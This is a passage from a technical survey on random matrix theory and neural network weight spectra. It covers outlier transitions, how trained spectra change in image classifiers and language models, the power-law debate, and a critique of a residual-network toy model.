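None of these training experiments included the two components that nearly all large networks use. The effect of these components on the random walk is easy to calculate for linear Gaussian layers.

A normalisation layer that divides the signal by its length stops the random walk of that length, but the angle between two inputs still follows one. If the angle is small, each layer multiplies its square by a sum of n − 1 squared normal numbers divided by an independent sum of n. The logarithm of this ratio has mean −1/n and variance about 4/n. With n = L = 64, the median squared angle falls to 0.37 of its initial value, the same as the squared length without normalisation, but varies more between networks. Normalisation therefore makes the choice of σ_w² almost irrelevant for the forward signal, but narrow, deep networks still lose the distinctions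 between inputs.

Residual connections reduce the random walk in the logarithm of the squared length. Suppose each block adds s·Wx to its input x. This multiplies the squared length by 1 + 2s·u + s²·v, where u is normal with mean 0 and variance 1/n, and v has mean 1 and variance 2/n. If s = 1, the variance of the logarithm is about 1.5/n per block, only slightly below the 2/n of a plain layer, and the mean squared length doubles at every block. If s = 1/√L, as in the recipe inherited from GPT-2, the variance over the whole network is about 4/n at any depth, and the mean squared length grows only by a factor of about e. At width 1024, the squared length at the output varies by about 6% between random draws.

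Kogler and colleagues' proof doesn't carry over to residual networks, which they leave as an open problem. Caesar notes that residual and convolutional layers change the recursions. Large language models are much too wide relative to their depth for any of this to matter at initialisation. At DeepSeek-V3's width of 7168, even a plain ReLU chain of 100 layers would have β = 0.07, and the median squared length would be within 4% of the mean.

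## What training does to the initial spectrum

Training changes a weight matrix from its random initial value W₀ to W₀ + ΔW. If the update ΔW has only a few important directions, most singular values still follow the Marchenko–Pastur law, and a few lie outside the bulk. If ΔW has about as many important directions as the layer has units, the bulk changes shape. The bulk keeps its initial shape in wide image classifiers with ten classes but not in language models.

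### The threshold for an outlier

Consider the update ΔW = θuvᵀ, where u and v are unit vectors that do not depend on W₀. On its own, this matrix has a single non-zero singular value, θ. Added to W₀, it produces an outlier only if

θ > σ_w γ^(1/4).

Below this threshold, the largest singular value stays at the edge of the bulk. Above it, the largest singular value is

s = √((θ² + σ_w²)(θ² + γσ_w²)) / θ.

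This is called the Baik–Ben Arous–Péché transition, after the three mathematicians who found it for covariance matrices in 2005. For a square layer with σ_w = 1, the threshold is 1 and the formula simplifies to s = θ + 1/θ.

The reason for the threshold is easiest to see in a symmetric matrix. Let M₀ be a large symmetric random matrix whose eigenvalues follow Wigner's semicircle from −2 to 2, and add θvvᵀ to it. If λ is an eigenvalue of the sum, with eigenvector x, then (λ − M₀)x = θ(v·x)v. Solving for x and taking the inner product with v gives

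1/θ = vᵀ(λ − M₀)⁻¹v.

Because v has no relation to the eigenvectors of M₀, the right-hand side is close to the average of 1/(λ − μ) over the eigenvalues μ of M₀. Outside the bulk, this average is largest at the edge, where it equals 1, and falls towards zero as λ grows. The equation therefore has a solution outside the bulk only if θ is greater than 1. For the semicircle, the average is (λ − √(λ² − 4))/2, which gives λ = θ + 1/θ. Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon (2026), in *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks*, obtain the same result as a warm-up for their theory of trained networks.

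The table shows the formula's values for a square layer with σ_w = 1. The last column gives the squared overlap between u and the left singular vector for the largest singular value.

| Strength θ | Largest singular value | Squared overlap with u |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 (the edge) | 0 |
| 1.1 | 2.009 | 0.17 |
| 1.25 | 2.05 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 5.2 | 0.96 |

At width 1024, one untrained layer in a hundred has a singular value above 2.012 (section 4). An update of strength 1.1 is therefore too weak to detect from the largest singular value alone, while one of strength 1.25 stands out. An update of strength 0.9 changes what the layer computes but produces no outlier.

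The threshold of 1 is also low relative to the Frobenius norm of W₀, which is about 32 at width 1024. A rank-one update with about 3% of that norm reaches the threshold. A random change with the same Frobenius norm as the update, spread over all directions, would have a largest singular value of only about 0.06.

### Updates that depend on the initial weights

The formula assumes that u and v are independent of W₀, but gradients contain activations and errors that have already passed through W₀. Park, Bocchi and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics*, solve a simple case exactly. A single linear layer learns the target matrix uvᵀ from unlimited Gaussian data. With learning rate ε, each gradient step replaces W by (1 − ε)W + εuvᵀ, so after t steps

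W_t = qW₀ + (1 − q)uvᵀ, with q = (1 − ε)ᵗ.

The random part has shrunk by the factor q, and the learned part has strength 1 − q. The threshold then becomes

q < 1/(1 + σ_w γ^(1/4)).

For a square layer with σ_w = 1, the outlier appears when q falls below one half, which happens at step 7 with a learning rate of 0.1 and at step 69 with a rate of 0.01. Doubling σ_w delays the outlier from step 7 to step 11, so learning becomes visible sooner when the initial variance is smaller. Park and colleagues map this dependence in a diagram of learning rate against initial variance and find a similar pattern in simulations of deep networks on real data.

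In this model the bulk eventually disappears, because unlimited data corrects the layer's errors in every direction. The bulk survives in a wide network trained on a limited number of examples. Each example in a batch contributes one rank-one matrix to the gradient, the product of an error vector g and a feature vector φ, so T steps with B examples per batch add at most BT such matrices. Lauditi and colleagues found that as the width grows with B and T fixed, the limiting bulk is exactly the initial Marchenko–Pastur law, and the outliers are the solutions of det A(z) = 0, where A is a 4BT × 4BT matrix. Its entries measure how strongly the vectors g and φ from different steps overlap, and how much each responds to the initial weights. The classical formula omits the response terms.

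The equation accurately predicted the growth of the largest eigenvalue in a network small enough to solve, a tanh network with three hidden layers trained on a polynomial function of one direction in a ten-dimensional input. The computation required grows as the cube of the number of rank-one matrices, so Lauditi and colleagues did not solve the equation for realistic tasks and instead looked at the spectra of trained networks.

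### Outliers that agree across widths

The experiments used residual convolutional networks with five residual blocks, between 256 and 2048 channels per layer, and μP scaling. Each network was trained on CIFAR-10 for 1000 steps of stochastic gradient descent, with batches of 128 images. For the spectra, the weights of a convolution were rearranged into a square matrix instead of the wide one in section 2, so the baseline is the quarter circle.

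At every width, the bulk stayed where it was at initialisation, while a few singular values moved out of it. These outliers followed nearly the same course at width 256 as at width 2048. This result is stronger than the weak convergence of section 1, because the individual singular values that carry the learned signal also settle as the width grows.

The bulk can stay in place, with few outliers, only because the updates keep falling along the same few directions. The number of examples would not by itself keep the outliers few, since a thousand steps with 128 images each add up to 128,000 rank-one matrices, many more than the dimensions of any of these weight matrices.

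This agreement depends on the parametrisation. In a square layer under μP, an update has an operator norm of order 1 at every width (section 4), the same order as the threshold. Under the neural tangent kernel parametrisation, which leads to lazy training at infinite width, updates become small compared with the initial weights as the network widens, and their effects on the spectrum become small too.

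Lauditi and colleagues compared the two parametrisations in deep linear networks whose width, input dimension and number of examples were all large and in fixed proportion. Under μP, the outliers left the bulk at similar times at different widths. The largest eigenvalue of the neural tangent kernel also grew in almost the same way across widths, whereas under the other parametrisation it depended strongly on width. That eigenvalue controls the largest learning rate at which training remains stable, so its similar growth plausibly explains why a learning rate tuned on a small μP network also works on a large one. The theory predicted that this transfer would succeed under μP and fail under the other parametrisation, though only for linear networks on random data.

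### When the whole bulk changes

The same picture failed on tasks with more outputs.

| Task | Outputs | Widths | Optimiser | Spectrum after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images | 10 | 256 to 2048 | stochastic gradient descent | bulk unchanged, a few outliers |
| ImageNet images | 1000 | 256 | Adam | bulk shifted left, with a tail beyond the edge |
| next-token prediction on web text | about 50,000 | 192 to 1536 | Adam with weight decay | whole distribution changed |

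Lauditi and colleagues trained an 18-layer residual network on ImageNet and saved its weights after 1000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million images. The test loss started to fall at around 100,000 images, and the spectrum of a hidden layer deformed during training. The deformation was more prominent in the six-layer language models, which were trained on four billion tokens.

The explanation they propose is the number of outputs. In a linear network, the update to a layer after one step is

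ΔW ∝ G B* Hᵀ,

where H contains the features entering the layer, B* is the target matrix with one row per output, and G carries the errors back from the outputs. The rank of ΔW is at most the number of outputs, C. With C = 10 the update can create at most ten outliers, whatever the width. If C grows in proportion to the width, the update affects a fixed share of the singular values and so changes the limiting distribution.

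Their model of this case lets the width N, the input dimension D and the number of outputs C grow together. After one gradient step the spectrum still converges to a fixed limit, but this limit is generally not the Marchenko–Pastur law, because it depends on the ratios N/D and C/D and on the strength of learning, γ₀. For a two-layer network much wider than its input, the largest eigenvalue of the first layer's weights approaches

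1 + γ₀²(1 + √(D/C))²,

and at finite width it exceeds this value by a fraction of about

(D/N) · [√(C/D) + (C/D)/(γ₀²(1 + √(C/D)))].

With as many outputs as inputs and γ₀ = 1, the limit for the edge of the spectrum is 5. The edge is 15% above this limit when the network is ten times as wide as its input, and 1.5% above it when the network is a hundred times as wide. The edge therefore still converges with width even when the whole bulk has moved.

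This account has gaps. The three experiments differ in optimiser as well as in number of outputs, since the CIFAR-10 networks used plain stochastic gradient descent and the others used Adam. The language models also had a weight decay of 0.1, which on its own would shrink every singular value by the same factor and so could shift a bulk but not change its shape. The ImageNet result comes from a single width, so it does not test convergence. The toy model covers only one step of a linear network, and its formula for the edge assumes a very wide network, while the language models had between 33 and 260 times as many outputs as units per layer.

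The fixed vocabulary creates the same difficulty here as it did for the embedding table in section 2. As a language model widens, the ratio of outputs to width falls, so we should not expect the trained spectra at widths 192 and 1536 to share a limiting shape. By this argument, a fixed bulk with a few outliers would return only at widths far above 50,000.

The number of outputs cannot be the only factor in the rank of the trained weights either. In *Approaching Deep Learning through the Spectral Dynamics of Weights*, Yunis, Patel and colleagues (2024) trained networks on the same task with true labels and with random labels. The random labels, which a network can only memorise, led to weights of much higher rank than the true labels did. Yunis, Patel and colleagues measured rank by the entropy of the singular values, normalised to sum to one. This entropy is low when a few values dominate.

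The same study tracked the singular values of image classifiers, image generators, speech recognisers and language models during training. In all of them the largest singular values grew disproportionately fast. Large singular values also grow faster than small ones in deep linear networks. The usual explanation for linear networks assumes that the singular vectors of neighbouring layers line up, but Yunis and colleagues did not generally find this in the practical networks. Weight decay strengthened the tendency towards low rank in every architecture.

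### The bulk of trained image classifiers

Thamm and colleagues had earlier concluded that most of a trained weight matrix remains random. They studied fully connected networks with hidden layers of 512 or 1024 units and a small convolutional network, all trained on CIFAR-10, and three large public networks trained on ImageNet (AlexNet, VGG16 and VGG19). In a layer of 512 units, the bulk of the trained spectrum still fitted a Marchenko–Pastur curve with parameters close to the initial ones, and a few larger singular values lay outside it.

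They then applied the local tests of section 3. In all 22 layers tested, the gaps between neighbouring singular values were compatible with the Wigner surmise at the 5% level. The fitted Brody parameter (1 for a random matrix) ranged from 0.79 to 1.04, and only two fits were more than two standard errors below 1. The number variance grew logarithmically with interval length, as it does for a random matrix, and differed little between trained and untrained layers.

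In a random matrix, the entries of each singular vector behave like independent normal numbers. Thamm and colleagues tested every vector against this distribution and averaged the p-values (the probabilities of a mismatch at least this large in a truly random vector) over 15 neighbouring vectors. Most vectors passed, but those with the largest singular values failed. Measuring how strongly each vector concentrates on a few entries led to the same result. In a convolutional layer with only 300 singular values, the vectors with the smallest singular values also deviated, although the test is less reliable with so few values.

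They also varied how far training moved the weights by multiplying the network's output by a constant. A large constant produces lazy training.

| Output multiplier | Regime | Test accuracy | Spectrum of the second hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | rich | 52.7% | many large singular values, unusual vectors at both ends |
| 1 | typical | 55.2% | some large singular values, unusual vectors at the top |
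| 5 | lazy | 50.4% | almost unchanged Marchenko–Pastur law |

The level spacings and the number variance agreed with random matrix theory in all three cases. These tests therefore cannot distinguish a layer that has learned a lot from one whose weights have barely changed, and passing them is weak evidence that the bulk contains nothing learned. The singular vectors and the shape of the spectrum did distinguish the three cases.

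Two differences can explain why the findings on AlexNet and the VGG networks seem to conflict with the deformed bulk that Lauditi and colleagues saw on ImageNet. The spacing test uses unfolded values, so a deformed bulk can pass it. The fully connected layers of AlexNet and VGG also have 4096 units, about four times the number of classes, whereas the residual network had 256 channels, about a quarter of the number of classes.

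### Small singular values in transformers

The same Leipzig group later found that language models also deviate at the lower end of the spectrum (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024, *Small Singular Values Matter*). They examined BERT, a 410-million-parameter Pythia model and the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. In every block of these models, query, key and value matrices feed the attention mechanism, which moves information between tokens, and an attention-output matrix writes the result back. An up-projection then expands the signal to a larger dimension, and a down-projection compresses it again.

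These matrices had changed by very different amounts, so a single spectrum for the whole trained network would hide the differences between them. The query matrices had clear outliers in all three models. The attention-output matrices stayed close to the Marchenko–Pastur law throughout, apart from an overall shrinkage that Staats and colleagues attribute to regularisation. In Pythia, the later of two blocks had many more large singular values than the earlier one.

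Staats and colleagues tested whether the deviations reflect the data by comparing the right singular vectors of each matrix with the eigenvectors of the activation covariance matrix, which are the main directions in which the matrix's inputs vary. For each singular vector, they took the largest overlap with any of these eigenvectors. In the 768 dimensions of BERT, a random vector typically reaches only about 0.12. In one of BERT's up-projections, the overlaps exceeded 0.5 at both ends of the spectrum and dropped sharply in between, where the singular values followed the Marchenko–Pastur law. In Pythia, the singular vectors with large singular values were already aligned with the data after 1000 training steps, while those with small singular values in the down-projection became aligned only late in training.

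The shape of the matrix helps explain why small singular values can matter. A square layer starts with many singular values near zero, so shrinking one further hardly makes its direction stand out. In a rectangular layer the lower edge is above zero (section 2), so training can push a value below that edge and reduce one direction relative to all the others. A small singular value can also matter because the inputs along its direction are large. If the activations along a direction are ten times their typical size, a singular value of 0.3 produces as much output there as a value of 3 does in a typical direction.

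Staats and colleagues fitted the Marchenko–Pastur law using the variance of each trained matrix, which can exaggerate deviations at the lower end. Large outliers raise the measured variance, which moves both predicted edges up. A single outlier of 10 in a 1024 by 4096 matrix raises the lower edge from 0.50 to about 0.52, enough to put some ordinary values below it. Neither the overlaps with the data nor the experiments that removed singular values depend on this fit.

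In those experiments, they sorted the singular values of each matrix into ten equal groups by size and set one group to zero in all matrices of the same type. They then measured the increase in perplexity, the exponential of the average prediction loss per token. Removing the largest tenth did the most damage for every type of matrix in Pythia. In the up- and down-projections, removing the smallest tenth did more damage than removing groups from the middle of the spectrum, even though it changed the weights least.

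Fine-tuning made the small singular values more important in a BERT model that Staats and colleagues tested on a set of yes-or-no questions. Removing the smallest tenth before fine-tuning left the accuracy unchanged, within the variation between five runs, but removing it after fine-tuning reduced the accuracy sharply. Staats and colleagues use this to explain why Hsu and colleagues, who fine-tuned before compressing, found small singular values essential, while Sharma and colleagues, who did not fine-tune, found that removing them could improve a model. The final version of *Small Singular Values Matter* adds that after fine-tuning the smallest tenth can be the third most influential part of the spectrum, and that removing the values outside the random-matrix prediction does far more damage than removing values from the bulk.

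The finding revises the 2022 picture, in which mainly the largest values carried information, although the rich network in the table above already had unusual vectors at the small end. It also limits the uses of the initial law. An engineer who compresses a transformer by keeping only the values above the upper edge would discard some of the directions whose values training had shrunk.

### Are the large values a power law?

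Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney interpret trained spectra differently. They sort weight matrices into phases that run from a random-like spectrum, through a bulk with separate spikes, to a heavy-tailed one. In their account, older and smaller networks have a scale that separates signal from noise, while the best modern ones have no such scale. The density of the eigenvalues of WWᵀ instead falls like a power law,

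ρ(λ) ∝ λ^(−α).

They claim that well-trained layers have a lower exponent α than undertrained ones, and that the average α over layers predicts, without any test data, which of several related models performs better. Their open-source program WeightWatcher computes these exponents, and other researchers use them to set the learning rate or the degree of pruning for each layer.

Martin and Hinrichs (2025), in *SETOL*, propose a semi-empirical theory of the exponent. They start from a statistical mechanics model in which one network learns to imitate another, and insert each layer's measured spectrum into the resulting formulas. In their theory, α = 2 marks ideal learning and the boundary between generalisation and overfitting. At this value the share of singular values above t falls like 1/t², which is also the borderline between finite and infinite weight variance from section 2. They report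 good agreement in a three-layer network and in large pretrained models. Mahoney (2025), in *Random matrix theory and modern machine learning*, lists another model of heavy-tailed spectra, developed with Zhichao Wang and Liam Hodgkinson.

Thamm and colleagues questioned whether the tails are power laws at all. On logarithmic axes, the cumulative distribution of a power law is a straight line whose slope gives the exponent. They measured the local slope along the tail with the Hill estimator, averaged over 20 neighbouring eigenvalues. In AlexNet and two smaller networks, the slope was not constant over any part of the tail. In VGG19, the exponent was roughly 1 for intermediate eigenvalues and rose to roughly 2 for the largest, so no single exponent fits the tail. Standard significance tests rejected a power law for six of eight spectra. Thamm and colleagues concluded that the exponent is a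 heuristic for comparing spectra and not a genuine property of the tail.

A partial defence of the power-law claim is that a finite matrix can follow a power law only over a limited range. For VGG19, a power law with an exponential cut-off fitted better than a pure one, as Martin and Mahoney had also reported. This defence supports the claim for one of the four networks, but not for AlexNet.

A separate criticism comes from researchers who use the exponents themselves. *Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias* (2025) points out that the fitted exponent depends on a layer's shape as well as on its training. The usual formula takes the k largest eigenvalues and computes

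α = 1 + k / Σᵢ ln(λᵢ/λ_{k+1}), with i running from 1 to k.

The estimator gives a value of α for any spectrum, including one with no tail. For an untrained Gaussian layer, with k equal to half the number of eigenvalues, the Marchenko–Pastur law gives α = 2.1 if the layer is square and 3.5 if it has four times as many inputs as outputs. The second layer would look much less well trained than the first, although neither has been trained. The square layer's value is also close to the supposed ideal of 2, so an α near 2 means little unless it is compared with the value at initialisation.

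That paper's remedy is to cut every matrix into overlapping blocks of the same aspect ratio and fit the exponent to their combined spectrum. Using the corrected exponents to decide how heavily to prune each layer of a seven-billion-parameter language model lowered its perplexity from 96 to 79 in one setting. The correction makes layers of different shapes comparable, and the improvement suggests that the exponent carries some information about training. The improvement does not show that the tails are power laws, since any measure of how far a spectrum has spread out could help in the same way.

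Martin's newest work relies less on exponents. Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Detecting Overfitting in Neural Networks During Long-Horizon Grokking Using Random Matrix Theory*, randomly shuffle the entries of a trained matrix and compare the resulting spectrum with the Marchenko–Pastur law. Shuffling destroys all correlations between weights but keeps their values. An outlier that survives must therefore come from the values, either because their mean is not zero or because a few of them are extremely large (sections 2 and 4). Prakash and Martin also centred the layers, which rules out a nonzero mean as the simple explanation.

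Prakash and Martin kept training three small networks after they had learned to generalise, until test accuracy fell again. One had hidden layers of 200 units and was trained on only 1000 handwritten digits for up to ten million steps. In its first layer, the shuffled spectrum matched the law closely before and at peak test accuracy, with a Kolmogorov distance of 0.012 before the peak. After the collapse, the distance was 0.30 and nine outliers had appeared. In all three networks, outliers that survived shuffling accompanied this late overfitting. Prakash and Martin also found many such outliers in OpenAI's open-weight models with 20 and 120 billion parameters, but have not tested whether they do any harm there.

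Solvable models suggest that neither side's description holds for every network. Lauditi and colleagues cite exact results for two-layer networks with quadratic activations, whose trained spectra range from a bulk with a few outliers to a heavy tail. The shape depends on the structure of the target and the amount of data.

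## What random-matrix toy models can show across architectures

Trained spectra vary so much that a random-matrix model meant to describe trained networks in general has to do more than resemble the spectrum of one network. The forum post mentioned in section 1 proposes such a model, and its argument has weaknesses common to many arguments of this kind.

### A residual network built from random matrices

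*Addendum: basic facts about language models during training*, by the AI safety company Conjecture, examined Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints from throughout training. Conjecture plotted the singular values of weight matrices from the middle block of an 800-million-parameter model. Early in training, the singular values of most of these matrices developed the same unusual distribution, which then hardly changed. It had more values near zero than a Gaussian matrix's distribution and a very long upper tail. The attention-output matrix's distribution stayed much closer to that of a Gaussian matrix. Other Pythia models, up to 1.3 billion parameters, had similar distributions.

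To explain the shape, Conjecture simulated a residual network at initialisation. Each of D blocks multiplies its input by an independent 1024 by 1024 Gaussian matrix, with standard deviation 1/√1024, and adds the result to the input. The whole network is then the single matrix

P = (I + W_D) ⋯ (I + W_1).

Multiplying out the brackets gives 2^D terms, one for each path a signal can take through some blocks and around the others. A product of normal variables is not normal, so the longer paths should make the output less Gaussian. Conjecture found that the output distribution looked similar to that of trained weights, especially at depths of about 10 to 20, a range that includes the 800-million-parameter model's 16 blocks.

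Conjecture tentatively concluded that the ideal weight distribution may depend mainly on the architecture and less on the training data, and that the depth at which the toy model fits best might indicate a network's "effective depth", the average length of the paths that contribute most to its output. An earlier discussion had also included the idea of sampling initial weights for new models from the distribution of trained weights.

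The comparison is between P, the map that the whole network computes, and a trained weight matrix, which is one factor of such a map. The post gives no mechanism that would make one factor resemble the product of all of them.

### Entries become Gaussian with width, singular values do not

Conjecture's explanation concerns products of individual numbers, but its histograms of trained weights show singular values. Width affects the two very differently.

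Consider a plain product of L Gaussian matrices of width n and variance 1/n. The entry in row i and column j is the inner product of row i of W_L with the vector v = W_{L−1} ⋯ W_1 e_j, where e_j is the j-th coordinate vector. For a given v, the entry is normal with variance |v|²/n, so its fourth moment is 3|v|⁴/n². The squared length |v|² is a product of L − 1 independent factors, each with mean 1 and mean square 1 + 2/n (section 6). The excess kurtosis of the entry is therefore

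3[(1 + 2/n)^(L−1) − 1].

ReLU networks have 5 instead of 2 (section 6), as Noci, Bachmann and colleagues showed in *Precise characterization of the prior predictive distribution of deep ReLU networks* (2021). The table gives both for 24 layers.

| Width | Excess kurtosis, linear | Excess kurtosis, ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3.1 | 13.9 |
| 1024 | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| 8192 | 0.017 | 0.042 |

At width 64, the product's entries have much heavier tails than the logistic distribution that Conjecture used for comparison, which has an excess kurtosis of 1.2. At width 1024 they are nearly normal, and at width 8192 they would be indistinguishable from normal numbers on a plot.

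The change occurs because each entry sums more terms as the width grows. At width 1 an entry is a single product of 24 normal numbers, with a kurtosis of 3^24, or about 3 × 10¹¹. At width n it is a sum of n^(L−1) such products, and sums of many terms tend towards the normal distribution. *Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA* (2026) analyses a case in which the sum has few terms. LoRA fine-tunes a model by adding a product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix, with K columns in one and K rows in the other. If both have Gaussian entries, each entry of the product is a sum of K independent terms with excess kurtosis 6, so its own excess kurtosis is 6/K. This is 0.75 for K = 8, but only 0.006 for two full matrices of width 1024.

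The distribution of the original weights also affects the result at order 1/n. Caesar calculated that weights with excess kurtosis γ₂ change the fourth cumulant of a unit in the next layer by order γ₂/n. When two matrices with uniform entries are multiplied, each entry of the product has excess kurtosis 0.24/n, compared with 6/n for Gaussian entries.

The ratio of depth to width determines how far the output is from normal (section 6). Noci and colleagues also proved that if depth grows faster than width, every even moment above the second diverges for a ReLU network's output. In Conjecture's simulation, the ratio was about 0.016 at 16 blocks, which is very close to the normal case.

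The identity terms in the residual model do not change this. To first order in 1/n, an off-diagonal entry of P has excess kurtosis of about (4.5D − 6)/n, which is 0.06 for 16 blocks at width 1024. Nica and Ortmann correct the normal density for a small excess kurtosis κ by multiplying it by 1 + κ(x⁴ − 6x² + 3)/24. With this correction, a little over 100 of the million entries should lie more than four standard deviations from zero, compared with 66 for a normal distribution. A histogram with a linear vertical scale would not show the difference.

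The singular values behave differently. With independent Gaussian W, the squared singular values of I + W have mean 2 and variance 3 at large width, so their relative variance (the variance divided by the squared mean) is 3/4. The factors are free in the sense of section 5, so relative variances add, and the total after 16 blocks is 12, compared with 1 for a single Gaussian matrix. This total does not depend on the width, so P has an excess of small singular values and a long upper tail however wide it is.

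A matrix can have nearly normal entries but a strongly non-Gaussian spectrum because its entries depend on one another. By the count used in section 5, only about 79 directions (1024/13) contribute substantially to the output of P, and every column of P is mostly a mixture of these directions.

If Conjecture's match concerned the entries, it would be a small effect that disappears with width. If it concerned the singular values, the effect persists at any width, but multiplying several independent random matrices always produces the same shape.

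### What effective depth could mean

The toy model is simple enough to make effective depth precise. Let each block add s·Wx to its input x, so that s = 1 is Conjecture's case. Different paths involve different products of independent matrices, so their contributions to the mean squared output add without cross terms. Paths through exactly k blocks contribute C(D,k)s^(2k), where C(D,k) is the number of ways to choose k blocks out of D. The average path length, weighted by these contributions, is

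D s² / (1 + s²).

Another definition takes the number of layers at which a plain chain of Gaussian matrices has the same relative variance as P. The relative variance of a plain chain equals its number of layers, and that of P is D(1 − 1/(1 + s²)²).

The ratio of the geometric mean of the singular values to their root mean square also measures their spread. For a plain chain of L layers, this ratio is e^(−L/2). For the residual network, the determinant of I + sW is the product of 1 + sμ over the eigenvalues μ of W, which spread evenly over a disc of radius 1 by the circular law. For s up to 1, the average of ln|1 + sμ| over this disc is zero, so the geometric mean is 1 at any depth. The root mean square after D blocks is (1 + s²)^(D/2), or 256 for 16 blocks with s = 1. The residual network therefore has the same ratio as a plain chain of D ln(1 + s²) layers.

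| Blocks | s | Average path length | Plain layers with the same relative variance | Plain layers with the same geometric mean ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 8 | 12 | 11.1 |
| 16 | 1/4 | 0.94 | 1.8 | 0.97 |
| 64 | 1 | 32 | 48 | 44.4 |
| 64 | 1/8 | 0.98 | 2.0 | 0.99 |

With s = 1, all three measures grow in proportion to the number of blocks, but by different factors. With s = 1/√D, the scaling inherited from GPT-2, the average path length is close to 1 for both 16 and 64 blocks. Effective depth at initialisation therefore depends at least as much on block scaling as on the number of blocks.

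The table also shows that, by both measures of spread, a 16-block residual network resembles a plain chain of 11 or 12 Gaussian layers. Even a good fit between a trained spectrum and the toy model would therefore not show that the network had residual connections, let alone how many blocks. Conjecture also accepted a wide range of depths. Between 10 and 20 blocks, the ratio of the geometric mean to the root mean square falls from 0.031 to 0.001. A numerical fit could easily separate these depths, so the match is loose.

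### How the trained models compare

For each trained matrix, Conjecture fitted a Gaussian and a logistic distribution to the weights, drew a control matrix of the same shape from each, and compared the singular values. By universality (section 2), both controls follow the same Marchenko–Pastur law because their entries are independent with finite variance. A departure from both therefore shows only that the trained weights are correlated or that some are extreme. Almost any trained layer with a changed bulk would also depart from both controls.

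The toy model uses square matrices, but the unusual distribution was clearest in the query-key-value and up- and down-projection matrices. The projections are rectangular, so they have no singular values near zero at initialisation (section 2). Their small singular values come from training, and a product of square random matrices does not explain them.

Conjecture also tested a prediction of its hypothesis, that weights should be more Gaussian in blocks near the output because those blocks have less depth ahead of them. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, this was roughly true of the matrices that write a block's results back into the network. The matrices that read a block's input were either stable across the blocks or had heavier tails near the end.

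Evidence from GPT-2-style models suggests the opposite. *Complexity-Guided Component-wise Initialization for Language Model Pretraining* analysed eleven of them and measured each matrix's effective rank, the exponential of the entropy described in section 7. Effective rank fell in the last few layers, most clearly in the matrices that write results back. These spectra became more concentrated towards the output, whereas a more Gaussian matrix would have a higher effective rank. The two studies use different measures, and the models also differ in training. Still, Pythia runs attention and the projections side by side, while GPT-2 runs them one after the other, so a rule derived from one family may not hold for the other.

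Conjecture found nearly identical histograms in models trained on text with and without duplicate documents removed. This shows that the shape is reproducible, but the two data sets are almost the same, so the comparison does little to separate the effect of architecture from that of data. The eleven GPT-2-style models are better evidence because they cover languages from Russian to Vietnamese, several tokenisers and different sizes, and their spectra follow similar trends with depth once each model's values are normalised. But all eleven share one architecture and one task, next-token prediction. In the experiments of Yunis and colleagues, described in section 7, networks trained on random labels had much higher rank than networks trained on true labels. Changing only the labels changed the spectrum, so the architecture alone does not determine it.

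Conjecture acknowledged that it did not know how far the findings extend to other architectures, since it had no comparable checkpoints for them.

### Why universal statistics cannot tell architectures apart

Some of the most reliable results on random matrices in deep learning concern statistics that take the same value for every network, so these results cannot explain why one network differs from another.

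Baskerville, Granziol and Keating (2021), in *Appearance of random matrix theory in deep learning*, studied the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to each pair of weights. Its eigenvalues measure how sharply the loss curves in different directions. Computing all of them is feasible only for small networks, so the Hessians in the experiments on handwritten digits had roughly 8,000 to 20,000 rows. Other experiments used a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a classifier on top of features from a pretrained 34-layer residual network, and a regression on bicycle rentals with 13 input features.

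Baskerville and colleagues looked at the gaps between neighbouring eigenvalues. Besides the unfolded spacings of section 3, they used the ratio r of each gap to the one before it, which needs no unfolding. For large real symmetric random matrices its density is close to

P(r) = 27(r + r²) / (8(1 + r + r²)^(5/2)).

The observed ratios followed this curve in all the networks, with no discernible difference between trained and untrained networks or between training and test data. Getting agreement for the unfolded spacings required discarding eigenvalues smaller than 10⁻²⁰, which made up 29 to 40% of each spectrum in one network. The overall density of eigenvalues looked nothing like a standard random-matrix law, with outliers and a large peak near zero.

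They then generated artificial Hessians from a random function and varied two of its parameters. Some densities were close to a semicircle and others had very different shapes, some with outliers, but the gap ratios were indistinguishable. The agreement across architectures is therefore strong evidence that local random-matrix statistics hold in small networks, but it also means that the gap ratios can't be used to tell which network produced them or whether it had learned anything.

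From this result, Baskerville and colleagues recommend that theories of loss surfaces assume local random-matrix statistics but not a particular overall density.

### The random teacher

A weight matrix can look random and still contain everything a network has learned. In an example from Thamm and colleagues, a student network is trained to reproduce the outputs of a teacher network that has the same architecture and random weights. Suppose the student succeeds perfectly by recovering the teacher's weights, possibly with its units in a different order. Reordering the units permutes the rows and columns of each matrix but leaves the singular values unchanged. The student's spectra therefore follow the Marchenko–Pastur law, its level spacings follow the Wigner surmise, and its singular vectors look random.

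The example is artificial, but it shows that these tests find learned structure only if that structure differs from noise. Thamm and colleagues argue that this assumption holds for image classification because the rule a network learns there can be encoded in a low-rank matrix.

Thamm and colleagues' own lazy network comes closer to the difficult case. Its second hidden layer still looked random after training (section 7), yet restoring that layer's initial weights lowered the network's test accuracy from 50.4% to 42.3%. The layer had learned something useful that the randomness tests could not detect. They suggest instead examining the difference between the final and initial weights, which in this network consisted of a random bulk and a low-rank contribution.

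### Predictions that can fail

Random-matrix models are more informative when they predict a quantity that differs between networks. In *Universal characteristics of deep neural network loss surfaces from random matrix theory*, Baskerville, Keating and colleagues (2022) asked whether the theory's tools apply only to toy models too far from real networks to be useful. They responded by predicting the outlying eigenvalues of the Hessian. They model the Hessian computed on a batch of b examples as s(b)X + A, where A is the Hessian over all possible data, X is the sampling noise, and s(b) is a factor that shrinks as the batch grows.

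The model does not require the entries of X to be Gaussian or independent. It assumes that the eigenvectors of X are spread evenly over all the weights, which is a universal property of many random matrices. If θ is an isolated eigenvalue of A and the noise eigenvalues have mean zero and variance k₂, the batch Hessian has an outlier near

θ + s(b)²k₂/θ.

This is the same expression as θ + 1/θ in section 7, with a noise level that depends on the batch size. The largest eigenvalues should therefore fall towards θ at a particular rate as the batch grows. This can be checked even in networks too large for their full Hessian to be computed. Baskerville and colleagues tested the prediction on several real networks and regard the results as indirect evidence that universal statistics are present there too.

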